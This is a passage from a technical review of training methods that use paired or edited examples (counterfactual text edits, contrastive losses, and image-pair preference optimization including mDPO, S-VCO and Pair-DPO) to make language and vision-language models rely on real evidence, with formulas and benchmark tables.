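An ordinary loss scores the original and the edited copy separately and ignores what changed between them. Teney and colleagues use this difference in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020). The gradient of a model's score with respect to its input is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. If an edit changed the correct answer, the gradient should point in the same direction as the edit.

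Let **x** and **x**′ be the numerical representations of the two inputs, and let **g** be the gradient at **x** of the score for the label of **x**′. *Gradient supervision* adds the cosine distance between the gradient and the edit to the ordinary loss:

*L*(GS) = 1 − **g**·(**x**′ − **x**) / (‖**g**‖ ‖**x**′ − **x**‖)

A linear model of film reviews might have one weight for opinion and one for genre, and an edit might change only the opinion. If the weights are equal, the extra loss is 1 − 1/√2, or 0.29. If opinion has three times the weight of genre, the loss is 0.05, and if genre has no weight, it is zero. But the loss would also push the second weight to zero if it belonged to real evidence that the editor left unchanged. Gradient supervision therefore doesn't correct for narrow edits and could make their effect worse.

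Pairs can also come from existing data, without editing. Teney and colleagues use the *complementary images* in VQA v2, a visual question answering dataset. These are pairs of similar photographs with different answers to the same question. For "Is the umbrella open?", one photograph might show an open umbrella and the other a closed one. The photographs also differ in background, lighting and much else, so the direction from one to the other indicates the relevant evidence less precisely than a careful edit would.

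### Comparing the pair with everything else

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, start from the problem that gradient supervision leaves open. They consider a small model that gives label 1 the probability σ(*w*ᵣ*x*ᵣ + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ), where σ is the logistic function, *x*ᵣ is the part that the editor revised and *x*ₖ is the part that the editor kept. Let *x*ᵣ be 1 in the original, whose label is 1, and −1 in the edited copy, whose label is 0. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of label 1 for the two versions, the ordinary loss is −log *p* − log(1 − *q*), and its derivatives are

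∂*L*/∂*w*ᵣ = −(1 − *p*) − *q*  ∂*L*/∂*w*ₖ = (*p* + *q* − 1)*x*ₖ

The derivative of the loss with respect to *w*ᵣ is always negative, so training keeps raising *w*ᵣ. If both weights start at zero, *p* and *q* always add up to 1, so the derivative with respect to the other weight stays at zero and the model never learns to use the part that the editor kept.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this effect myopia in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*. They use a different linear method from Joshi and He's and measure the angle between each classifier and the ideal one, but their formula implies the same threshold, half of the evidence, as the corrected calculation above.

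The remedy in *PairCFR* is a *contrastive loss*, which compares each example with the others in its batch, the group that the model processes in one training step. It pulls examples with the same label together and pushes examples with different labels apart. For an example *i*, the loss is the average over all examples *p* with the same label of

−log [ exp(*s*ᵢₚ/τ) / (exp(*s*ᵢₚ/τ) + Σₙ exp(*s*ᵢₙ/τ)) ]

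Here *s* is the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of two examples, the sum covers every example *n* with a different label, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The total loss is λ*L*(contrastive) + (1 − λ)*L*(ordinary), with λ between 0 and 1.

One of the examples with a different label is the edited copy, which differs from the original only in the edited words. The rest are unrelated texts, which the model can also tell apart from the original by the words that the editor kept. Larger batches give the unrelated texts more of the weight in the formula. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the similarity to the original is 0.8 for an example with the same label, 0.9 for the edited copy and 0.2 for each unrelated text. With one unrelated text, the edited copy has 48% of the weight and the unrelated text has 12%. With 20 unrelated texts, the edited copy has 15% and the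 unrelated texts together have 73%. In the experiments, accuracy rose with batch size at first and then levelled off or fell slightly.

However, unrelated texts also differ in spurious features. If most of the unfavourable reviews in a batch are of horror films, the contrastive loss rewards the model for using the genre. The argument shows that the model will use more of the input, but the additional part may not be evidence.

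Qiu and colleagues tested their method on the edits written by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's workers. The table gives average accuracy on data from new sources. For inference, this data includes three stress tests with added phrases or misspellings. The training sets for each task were the same size. "Paired" means that an original and its edited copies were always in the same batch.

| Training data | Loss | Sentiment, BERT | Sentiment, RoBERTa | Inference, BERT | Inference, RoBERTa |
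|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | Ordinary | 85.4% | 87.1% | 52.4% | 64.7% |
| No edits, with paraphrases | Contrastive | 85.8% | 89.3% | 52.4% | 65.9% |
| Edits, shuffled | Ordinary | 86.3% | 87.6% | 52.7% | 63.8% |
| Edits, paired | Ordinary | 86.6% | 87.8% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Edits, paired | Gradient supervision | 86.6% | 88.1% | 54.2% | 65.1% |
| Edits, shuffled | Contrastive | 87.2% | 89.1% | 54.2% | 65.3% |
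| Edits, paired | Contrastive | 87.7% | 89.9% | 55.6% | 66.8% |

Pairing and the contrastive loss each helped, and combining them worked best. Gradient supervision added little to pairing, clearly improving on pairing alone in only two of eight comparisons (four models on two tasks). For RoBERTa, most of the gain on sentiment did not require edits, since a contrastive loss with paraphrases reached 89.3%.

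Pairing made the most difference on the negation stress test. RoBERTa scored 52.5% without edits and 45.8% with shuffled edits, a drop consistent with the harm that Huang and colleagues found. It scored 54.4% with pairing alone and 55.2% with the contrastive loss added.

The paper also tests whether more varied edits improve accuracy. T5, another language model, averaged 58.6% accuracy on new inference data when trained with one edited copy per original, and 64.5% with four. A model trained on 20,000 unedited pairs scored 61.2%. But the additional copies also enlarged the training set from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Most of the advantage over the 20,000 pairs came from a single stress test about word overlap. No test in the paper consists of label-changing edits of a type missing from training.

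### Adding an answer-preserving copy

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, train on groups of three: an original *x*, a copy *x*⁺ with the same label and a copy *x*⁻ with a different one. GPT-4o-mini writes *x*⁻. To make *x*⁺, a program replaces a few unimportant words, such as "for" or "the", with a placeholder. The contrastive loss is

max(0, average of [*d*(*x*, *x*⁺) − *d*(*x*, *x*⁻)] + α)

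where *d* is the distance between the model's representations. The loss reaches zero once the label-changing copies are, on average, further from the originals than the answer-preserving copies by a margin of α. The model therefore has to react to one kind of edit and disregard the other.

Bae and colleagues decide which words are unimportant by deleting one part of speech at a time and measuring how much accuracy an ordinary fine-tuned classifier loses. This is somewhat circular, because if that classifier relies on spurious words such as "horror" and "romantic", deleting the nouns and adjectives will lower its accuracy, and the method will treat those words as important.

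Bae and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on film reviews. *SALAD* raised its accuracy on human-edited reviews from 92.3% to 95.9%, on film-review sentences from 79.4% to 92.7%, and on tweets from 73.0% to 85.4%. A simpler method, randomly swapping, inserting and deleting words without changing the labels, achieved much of this gain, reaching 93.7%, 89.7% and 81.2%. In detecting sexist posts, *SALAD* raised accuracy on human-edited copies from 49.2% to 88.5%, but on tweets from a new source only from 81.0% to 83.4%. The human edits all turn sexist posts into harmless ones, so a model can do well on them by flagging fewer posts. As in the other studies, people wrote the test edits and a language model wrote the training edits, and Bae and colleagues did not check whether the types of edit differed.

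### Swapping the answer in a passage

All of these methods choose from a fixed set of labels. *COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) edits passages for questions with free-form answers. GPT-4o-mini picks a new answer of the same kind as the old one (a person, place, organisation, date or number) and rewrites the passage to support it. A small student model then learns from a larger teacher's answers to both versions.

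To filter the edits, the researchers ask whether the teacher gives the new answer and whether it needs the passage to do so. For a question *Q*, an edited passage *C*′ and a new answer *A*′, the score is

CFD = [*L*(*A*′ | *Q*, *C*′) / *L*(*A*′ | *Q*)] / (*F* + δ)

The numerator is the teacher's loss on the new answer with the passage, divided by its loss without the passage. *F* measures how much the teacher's own answer overlaps with the new one, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better. If the passage reduces the loss from 4 to 0.2 and the teacher's answer matches the new one exactly, the score is about 0.05. If the teacher predicts the new answer almost as well without the passage, the ratio is near 1 and the filter may reject the edit.

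The comparison has a matched budget of 16 to 256 examples. The baseline student learns from ordinary passages only, and the *COFFEQA* student from half as many passages plus an edited copy of each. These are the average F₁ scores:

| Test | T5, ordinary → with edits | Qwen2.5, ordinary → with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 66.4 → 69.3 | 66.2 → 67.7 |
| Three new sources | 53.4 → 54.5 | 57.1 → 57.8 |
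| Passages with swapped answers | 66.7 → 69.6 | 49.2 → 53.6 |

The baseline may be weaker than it looks. Both students learn from the passages the teacher is least certain about, and Kehelella and Dutta found that such passages make poor training data for a student. For the student trained with edits, edited copies replace half of these passages, so some of the gain could come from having fewer difficult passages. With only 16 examples, the Qwen2.5 student did slightly worse with edits on all three new sources.

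T5 gained no more on swapped answers than on ordinary passages, which looks like a general improvement in reading. Qwen2.5 gained 4.3 points on swapped answers and 1.5 on ordinary passages, so it seems to have become more sensitive to the evidence. But the test and training edits both replace an answer with another of the same kind. The test has no passages where a negation or a reversed comparison changes the answer.

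## Image pairs that make a vision-language model look

Vision-language models write free text, so a training pair can't just have two different labels. Developers often train these models on preferences instead, showing them two answers to the same question about an image and marking one as better. A model can learn a lot from such data without using the image. Since 2024, researchers have tried to correct this by comparing images as well as answers.

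### Direct preference optimization

The usual way to train on preferences is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model to score answers, and then trained the language model to get high scores. DPO needs no reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference, and uses the change in an answer's probability since the start of training as an implicit reward:

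*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)]

Here *x* is the input, *y* is an answer, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference give to that answer, and β is a constant, often 0.1. If people prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂, the loss is

*L* = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

where σ is the logistic function. Both rewards are zero at the start, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 (with β = 0.1).

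This is a *response-side pair*, with one input and two answers. Because both answers share the input, we can't tell from the loss whether the model used it. For example, if the better answers in a dataset tend to be more cautious, the model can lower the loss by becoming more cautious about every image. Xu and colleagues' argument about documents also applies here if each question comes with only one image.

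### Training with the images removed

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, checked how much the images contribute to training. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Bunny-v1.0-3B on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with all the images removed. They tested both versions on MMHalBench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 0 to 6 and looks for *hallucinations*, statements that the image does not support. The version trained without images scored about as well as the other, or slightly better.

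The experiment suggests that the small gain in score from DPO with images, from 2.11 to 2.28, did not depend on the images. It doesn't show that the model could do without images altogether, because the model had learned to use them before this stage and was given them during the test. The test is also small. Every score for a question type is a multiple of one twelfth, which suggests 12 questions for each of the eight types.

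Their method, mDPO, adds an *input-side pair*, which has one answer and two inputs, only one of which supports the answer. If *m*₁ is the original image, *m*₂ is a worse one and *q* is the question, the additional loss is

−log σ(*r*(*m*₁, *q*, *y*₁) − *r*(*m*₂, *q*, *y*₁))

If training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely with either image, the two rewards rise equally and this loss stays at 0.69. The loss falls only if the answer's probability depends more on the image than it did in the reference model.

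Wang and colleagues make the worse image by randomly cropping the original. They say they crop less than 20% of it, but it is unclear whether that part is kept or removed. When they used an unrelated image instead, the MMHalBench score was 2.81, compared with 2.96 for crops, so most of the gain did not require the images to match closely. The difference was larger on Object HalBench, which checks the objects named in descriptions of photographs. After training with unrelated images, 40.7% of descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 27.0% after training with crops.

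The last part of mDPO is a *reward anchor*. DPO only compares two answers, so its loss can fall while both become less likely. If the preferred answer's probability halves and the rejected one's falls to a tenth, the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.62. The anchor adds the loss −log σ(*r*(*m*₁, *q*, *y*₁) − δ), with δ = 0 by default. In this example the added loss rises from 0.69 to 0.73, so training to reduce it pushes the preferred answer's probability back up.

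The 3B model's results on MMHalBench and on AMBER, a set of about 1,000 images with lists of the objects in them, were:

| Measure | Base | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench score | 2.11 | 2.28 | 2.96 |
| MMHalBench answers with a hallucination | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | 64.9% | 58.9% | 37.7% |
| AMBER: named objects that are not in the image | 9.8% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
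| AMBER: objects in the image that the model names (coverage) | 75.6% | 74.1% | 67.4% |

The MMHalBench score was 2.36 without the input-side loss and 2.50 without the anchor, so neither part alone produced most of the gain.

The fall in coverage matters because the model lost more correct mentions than it avoided false ones. For every 100 objects in the images, the base model named about 76 and added roughly eight that were not there, while the mDPO model named about 67 and added three or four. Coverage did not fall for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a larger model, which scored 51.8% before training and 52.4% after mDPO. However, its MMHalBench score also rose less, from 2.19 to 2.39.

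Half of the 3B mDPO model's gain over DPO on MMHalBench came from questions with a false premise about the image, where the DPO model scored 1.50 and the mDPO model scored 4.17. On questions about object attributes, the base model scored 3.92, the DPO model 3.25 and the mDPO model 3.08. The mDPO model had become much better at noticing that something was missing from the image, without getting better at describing the objects in it.

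### Recognising damage instead of reading the image

Cropping is often visible in the image. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, object that a model can satisfy mDPO's input-side loss by learning to recognise damaged images and making every answer less likely when given one, without comparing any detail of the image with the answer.

They did not test whether mDPO models take this shortcut. The shortcut alone would not help with the undamaged images in the benchmarks, so the models must have learned something else too. The unrelated images that worked nearly as well on MMHalBench were also undamaged. Still, the loss allows the shortcut, and whatever a model gains from it is wasted.

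The alternative, S-VCO, uses two images that each match a different answer. In one pair, a woman sweeping the floor has blonde hair in one image and black hair in the other, and the two answers differ in the same way. For the answer *y*₁, which matches image *i*₁ and contradicts *i*₂, the loss has two terms:

- **Attend:** −log σ(*r*(*i*₁, *y*₁) − *r*(no image, *y*₁))
- **Reject:** −log σ(*r*(no image, *y*₁) − *r*(*i*₂, *y*₁))

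The matching image should make the answer more likely than it is with no image, and the contradictory image should make it less likely. In mDPO, the input-side loss can fall just because the answer becomes less likely with the worse image, even if its probability with the right image doesn't change. The attend term used here would not change in that case, because it compares the matching image with no image.

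Wu and colleagues chose this midpoint after finding that a vision-language model, on average, predicted 1,000 captions best with no image and worst with the matching image. The captions' style may partly explain this, since they were short and unlike the answers such a model usually writes.

The full loss adds the same two terms for the other answer, *y*₂, with the images exchanged. The exchange matters because software generated or edited most of the contrasting images, and they may share a recognisable look. Suppose a model lowers the reward of every answer by 1 whenever an image looks edited. The reject term for *y*₁ falls from 0.69 to 0.31, but the attend term for *y*₂ rises from 0.69 to 1.31, so the total loss rises. Without the exchange, this shortcut would have lowered the loss. Pairing real images, as Pair-DPO does with pathology slides, also avoids the problem.

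### The contrast dataset and its filters

The training data, called MVC, has 11,149 image pairs from two existing collections. In 7,189 pairs, the images differ in an object or in an attribute such as colour, shape or size. In another 919 they differ in the number of objects, and in the remaining 3,041 they differ in the objects' positions.

Generated images do not always show the intended change, so Wu and colleagues filtered most of the pairs with two image encoders. They kept a pair if its similarity was above 0.7 in an encoder of the kind that vision-language models use and below 0.5 in DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. The model's own encoder represents the two images in each remaining pair similarly, even though they differ in visible detail. GPT-4o then wrote a question for each pair and reworded the captions as answers. Training on the resulting data gave an average gain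 of 8.6%, compared with 6.8% for the same number of unfiltered pairs with their original captions.

These are the results for LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B. "Ordinary" pairs are a sample from the preference data that mDPO used. The last column averages the relative gains on nine measures from eight benchmarks:

| Training | Pairs | MMHalBench | CVBench | MMVP | ScienceQA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
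| None | None | 2.74 | 67.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | |
| DPO | Ordinary | 2.70 | 68.1% | 70.0% | 74.8% | −0.1% |
| mDPO | Ordinary | 2.97 | 68.0% | 69.0% | 74.5% | 1.9% |
| DPO | MVC | 2.92 | 68.8% | 71.3% | 73.8% | 4.7% |
| mDPO | MVC | 3.04 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 74.7% | 4.7% |
| S-VCO, one answer only | MVC | 3.16 | 70.1% | 71.7% | 74.4% | 6.0% |
| S-VCO | MVC | 3.28 | 71.0% | 73.0% | 73.9% | 8.6% |

Changing the data helped about as much as changing the loss. Plain DPO, which makes no comparison between images, went from no gain to a 4.7% gain when trained on MVC. The two answers in an MVC pair differ mainly in one visible detail, so it is harder for the model to prefer the right one on style alone. The symmetrical loss added another four points. Part of its advantage over the one-answer version may come from training on twice as many answers.

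Ordinary fine-tuning on both halves of each pair, the closest equivalent to counterfactually augmented data, made the model 2.0% worse on average. The two answers share most of their words, so most of the training loss in ordinary fine-tuning probably comes from wording unrelated to the contrast.

S-VCO did not always help. Accuracy on ScienceQA fell by 0.9 points, but the method had little to gain on that benchmark because images improve the base model's score by only about 4%. The results on MMVP, which tests visual details that models often miss, are more informative. Accuracy rose by four points for LLaVA-Next-Interleave but stayed at 56.0% for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, even though LLaVA-1.5-7B had the larger average gain over all benchmarks (12.2%).

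The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best average on these same benchmarks. They did this for every method, so the comparisons between methods are more reliable than the gains.

The training data included all four types of contrast. The researchers set aside 240 random pairs for validation, but they did not hold out a whole type or break down the benchmark results by type. The experiment therefore cannot show whether training on changed colours makes a model more sensitive to changed numbers. The researchers do suggest that a wider range of contrasts might teach a model a wider range of visual features.

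### Four ways to make the worse input

Four methods from 2026 edit the input in different ways. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers up an object that the model expects to see. *VEPO* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) blacks out the part of the image that the question is about. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) erases a key region or adds noise. The C²-DPO method, from *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026), usually leaves the image alone and removes the accompanying caption.

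| Method | Worse input | What the loss compares | What the main tests measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HII-DPO | Object covered up | Two sentences about the edited image | Mentions of absent objects |
| VEPO | Most relevant 20% of the image blacked out | One answer with two images | Yes/no questions about objects in three languages |
| P2-DPO | Key region erased, or noise added | Two answers, and also two images | Hallucinations, use of the right region, resistance to noise |
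| C²-DPO | Caption removed | The preference between two answers, with and without the caption | Mentions of absent objects |

**HII-DPO** looks for images where the model's descriptions follow its prior rather than the image. A detector finds an object, such as the sink in a bathroom, and a program covers it until the detector no longer recognises it. The model then describes the image ten times, and the researchers keep the image if at least five descriptions still mention the sink. For training, they pair two sentences that continue the same description, one accurate and one containing a hallucinated object. Both describe the covered image, so this is a response-side pair on an edited input.

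On about 800 new images with covered objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of its descriptions before training and 18.8% afterwards. When asked directly whether the object was visible, it wrongly said yes 52.2% of the time before training and 28.1% afterwards. Training on images with objects covered at random, without checking that the model still named them, reduced these rates only to 37.2% and 40.3%. But the test uses the same kind of edit as the training, and the correct answer to every direct question is no, so a model that always said no would get a perfect score on those questions.

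Yang and colleagues also added input-side pairs made with the covered images to SENTINEL, an existing preference dataset. The share of descriptions mentioning the missing object fell from 38.8% to 8.6%, but accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points on all four general benchmarks. They suggest, plausibly, that accuracy fell because the loss makes the whole answer less likely with the covered image, including the parts that are still true. If an answer describes a mirror, a towel and a sink, and only the sink is covered, the model is also penalised for mentioning the mirror and the towel. It may then say less, which could also explain mDPO's loss of coverage.

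**VEPO** applies input-side pairs to languages in which vision-language models are weaker. It gives LLaVA-1.5-7B a question in English, finds the 20% of image patches that receive the most attention in the model's middle layers, and blacks them out. The model then trains on the same question in another language, with the same answer and both the original and the blacked-out image.

On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image, the average F₁ rose from 0.731 to 0.766 in Chinese and from 0.742 to 0.794 in French. Blacking out random patches instead of removing the relevant part gave 0.745 in Chinese. Both kinds of image have the same amount of visible damage, so recognising damage cannot easily explain the additional gain from removing the relevant part. That gain is only 0.021, though, and comes from a single training run.

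The largest improvement was in Hindi, from 0.302 to 0.644, but the final score is still low. If half of the correct answers are yes, as in the standard version of POPE, a model that always said yes would score 0.667. Training on Hindi pairs alone was unstable, so Fu and colleagues had to add an equal number of English pairs. On another benchmark, MME, perception scores rose in all three languages, but reasoning scores fell by about 13% in Chinese and 15% in French.

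**P2-DPO** has the model write both the preferred and the rejected answer itself. For the preferred answer, it is given the original image and an enlarged crop of the region that received the most attention. For the rejected answer, it is given the image with that region partly erased. DPO then trains the model to favor the preferred answer when given only the original image. An additional loss makes the preferred answer more likely with the crop than with the erased region. Without this loss, the average F₁ on POPE fell from 87.4 to 86.2.

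Another set of pairs teaches the model to give the same answer for a noisy image as for the clean one. This is the opposite of what mDPO teaches about damaged images, but it makes sense if the noise leaves the evidence visible, because the correct answer has not changed. If the noise is heavy, the model may instead learn to guess at details the noise has hidden. Zhang and colleagues report correct answers about images that people find hard to recognise, which could reflect either better vision or better guessing.

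**C²-DPO** starts from preference data in which each image has a helpful caption. Ko and colleagues measured how much the difference in reward between the two answers shrank when they removed the caption:

gain = [*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)] − [*r*(*x*′, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*′, *y*₂)]

Here *x* includes the caption and *x*′ does not. The gain was close to zero for most examples after training with DPO and two of its variants. The paper calls this context blindness, but a small gain is not necessarily a fault, because the image still contains the evidence and a model that could read it perfectly would not need the caption. The finding that models with a larger gain hallucinated less is better evidence that a small gain is a problem.

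C²-DPO adds the loss −log σ(gain) and an ordinary DPO loss on the input without the caption. The second loss stops the model from increasing the gain just by getting worse when the caption is missing. On Object HalBench, 2.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's descriptions contained a hallucinated object after DPO on the same data, compared with 1.6% after C²-DPO. If the test had 300 descriptions, as in the mDPO experiments, that is a difference of about three descriptions. Removing the image instead of the caption gave the same result on Object HalBench. On AMBER, 18.2% of descriptions contained a hallucination with the image removed, compared with 17.5% for DPO and 16.1% with the caption removed.

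None of the four papers trains on some types of edit and tests on others, or reports results on edited images like those in PriVE-Bench. The closest test they use is HallusionBench, which includes controlled pairs of images and questions. P2-DPO raised overall accuracy on it from 48.2% to 55.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 61.0% to 65.2% for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The reported gains for HII-DPO and C²-DPO were below one point. These small gains suggest that a large drop in hallucinated objects does not necessarily make a model much better at other visual distinctions.

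### Seeing and using what is seen

Training on image pairs could help a model see details that it used to miss, or make it use details that it already sees. Several of these experiments suggest that models often fail to use what they see. Before any HII-DPO training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the covered object in 47.0% of its descriptions. When asked directly whether that object was visible, it wrongly said yes only 3.6% of the time, so it could usually tell that the object was missing. The 47.0% is high by design, because the researchers had chosen images that cause false descriptions.

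Zhang and colleagues selected questions about text in images where the position of the answer is known and LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the right region, on average, at least 14 times as much attention as the rest of the image. Its accuracy on these was still only 66.3%. Standard DPO increased average attention to the right region but not accuracy, which was 65.7%, while P2-DPO raised accuracy to 70.1%. Attention to the right place does not prove that a model has recognised what is there, so these results are weaker evidence than those from the direct questions about missing objects.

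The clearest evidence comes from experiments that used worked examples in the prompt and no training, which Wang and colleagues at Princeton (not the group behind mDPO) reported in October 2026. As with the 235B version of Qwen3-VL, the examples helped the 32B version on edited images, where accuracy rose by 15.1 points, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 points. Across models of about this size from five families, accuracy on both kinds of image combined rose by 9.7 to 30.3 points. Vo and colleagues had found little benefit from examples, and the Princeton group thinks this is because they used too few, with too little variety in the answers.

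They then looked inside the models. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, some image patches lead the model to represent "peacock", which supports the prior that it has two legs, and others lead it to represent the visible legs. With examples in the prompt, the models paid less attention to the patches supporting the prior and more to those showing the legs. The researchers also tried blocking the patches that supported the prior, without giving any examples. Gemma-4 31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, and Qwen3-VL 32B's rose by 14.2 points. Blocking the same number of random patches helped less on all five tasks. The models therefore already had the information needed for many of the correct answers, but the prior was interfering with its use.

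Examples helped less when the edited animals had four or five legs. They also did not reliably help models count 8 to 16 simple shapes, where no animal suggests a usual number, and accuracy fell for some counts. Smaller models gained less, and the 8B model's accuracy on edited images fell by 11.5 points on questions about which way an object was facing. Reducing the influence of a model's prior is not enough when the model cannot perform the visual task reliably.

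Training on a few types of image pair might improve a model's use of visual evidence in general if its main problem is failing to use what it sees. If the main problem is failing to see, each visual skill may need its own training. The Princeton results suggest that, on simple tasks, large models mainly fail to use what they see, but they do not establish that the improvement would carry over to other tasks. In the main experiments, the examples came from the same task as the question and included edited images, so a model could learn that the usual answer was unreliable for that task. These experiments do not show whether examples of animals in unusual colours would help a model count legs.

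## Pathology slides paired by opposite findings

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining slides of thin, stained tissue, and developers have built many vision-language models that answer questions about scans of these slides. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could tell if a lymph node contains metastases, which are cancer that has spread from a tumour elsewhere. Each model answered when given a blank image, the whole slide, and only the region experts had marked as cancer. Most models gave the same answers all three times.

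The 129 slides are the test set of CAMELYON16, a competition in finding metastases. A technician and a doctoral student outlined the metastases by hand, and breast pathologists checked the outlines (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018, *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*). According to *A generalized deep learning framework for whole-slide image segmentation and analysis*, 80 of the 129 slides have no metastasis, so a model that always answers "no" is right on 62% of them.

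Larger sets of questions give similar results. SlideChat is a model built to read whole slides. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, an overlapping group (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked it 1,227 multiple-choice questions. It got 74.82% right with the slide and 74.41% without, and giving it another patient's slide made no measurable difference. The language model SlideChat was built from scored 43.52% without the slide, so SlideChat had gained about 31 points from regularities in its training data.

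General-purpose models make more use of the images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* that Gemini-3-Pro averaged 76.0% on five pathology benchmarks with images and 53.5% without them. Training on pathology can even reduce how much a model gains from the images. On one of these benchmarks, the specialist model Patho-R1 beat the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 11.5 points with images and by 17.3 points without them.

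### A second patient instead of an edit

The methods in the previous section crop, cover or generate images, which is hard to do faithfully with a pathology slide. A scan has around 10 billion pixels, which models process as thousands of small tiles. Many findings also aren't discrete objects that an editor could remove. Necrosis (dead tissue) can spread through a tumour, and a tumour's grade describes how abnormal its cells and structure look overall. An editor would have to change many tiles consistently, and nobody would have verified the new label.

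Zhang, Zhou and colleagues use a slide from a second patient instead of an edited image. Pathology reports for many patients record whether the same standard findings are present, such as necrosis, invasion of blood or lymph vessels, and cancer at the edge of the removed tissue. For the question "Is necrosis present in the invasive ductal carcinoma?", the researchers pair a breast cancer slide reported to show necrosis with one reported not to. Both images are real, like the photographs in VQA v2.

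The two patients have the same type of cancer, and their slides come from the same *tissue source site*, the institution that supplied the specimen. Matching the site matters because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model can identify the site from a slide almost perfectly. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the encoder TITAN gave slides from different sites an average similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.74 for slides from different patients at the same site. If one hospital treats more necrotic tumours than another, a model could use the staining to guess whether a tumour is necrotic.

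The same audit found that one popular training set contained every patient in another benchmark's test set. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues therefore built their own benchmark, CleanSlide, with 148,654 four-option questions about 9,985 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. No patient or site appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. A language model given no slides still answers 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. One sample question on the CleanSlide release page asks which feature is "typically observed" in a glioblastoma, a brain tumour. Anyone who knows the disease can answer it without a slide.

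### The Pair-DPO loss

DPO compares two answers to one input. Pair-DPO compares the same answer on two slides, and does this for both answers. Let *x*₁ be the slide with necrosis and *x*₂ the slide without it, and let *y*₁ be "present" and *y*₂ "absent". With the DPO reward *r* and β = 1, the loss is

*L*(pair) = −½ log σ(*r*(*x*₁, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*₂, *y*₁)) − ½ log σ(*r*(*x*₂, *y*₂) − *r*(*x*₁, *y*₂))

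Each term has the form of mDPO's input-side loss, but the worse image is a real slide that supports the other answer. To see what happens to the prior, let *c* stand for everything the slides share: the question, the options, the cancer type and the site. Split the reward into a part that depends only on the answer and *c*, and a remainder δ that depends on the particular slide:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r̄*(*y*, *c*) + δ(*x*, *y*, *c*)

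The first difference in the loss is then

*r*(*x*₁, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*₂, *y*₁) = δ(*x*₁, *y*₁, *c*) − δ(*x*₂, *y*₁, *c*)

The shared part cancels, and it cancels in the second difference too.

For example, suppose that the reference model ignores the slides and gives "absent" a probability of 70% on both, and that further training raises this to 90%. On each slide, the reward for "absent" is log(0.9/0.7), or 0.25, and the reward for "present" is log(0.1/0.3), or −1.10. Neither reward differs between the slides, so the Pair-DPO loss stays at log 2, or 0.69. Ordinary DPO would encourage this change even though the model has learned nothing about tissue. If necrosis is absent from 80% of the training slides, the average DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50.

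Suppose instead that training raises the probability of "present" to 50% on the necrotic slide and lowers it to 20% on the other. The differences are log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 and log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and the Pair-DPO loss falls to 0.41.

The cancellation is exact for a model that ignores the slide, but only approximate for one that reads it. Probabilities have to add up to one, so a change in the prior does not add the same amount to the reward on both slides once the model treats them differently. The toy model of Xu and colleagues, with prior *u* and evidence weight *v*, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Here the reference ignores the slide:

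| Prior *u* | Evidence weight *v* | Ordinary loss over the pair | Pair-DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.02 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.39 |

With *v* = 1, raising the prior from 0 to 3 adds 0.76 to the ordinary loss and 0.08 to the Pair-DPO loss. Pair-DPO therefore trains a model to use the slide but does little to reduce its prior.

PairSlide, the model trained with this loss, uses SlideChat's design. Its final training stage has 2,000 steps. About 26% of them use a pair of slides, and the loss for these steps is the ordinary loss on both slides plus five times the Pair-DPO loss. The other steps use ordinary questions.

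### Three measures of evidence use

*Evidence-weighted accuracy* (EWA) combines accuracy with the slide, *a*, and the blind score, *b*:

EWA = *a* × max(0, (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*))

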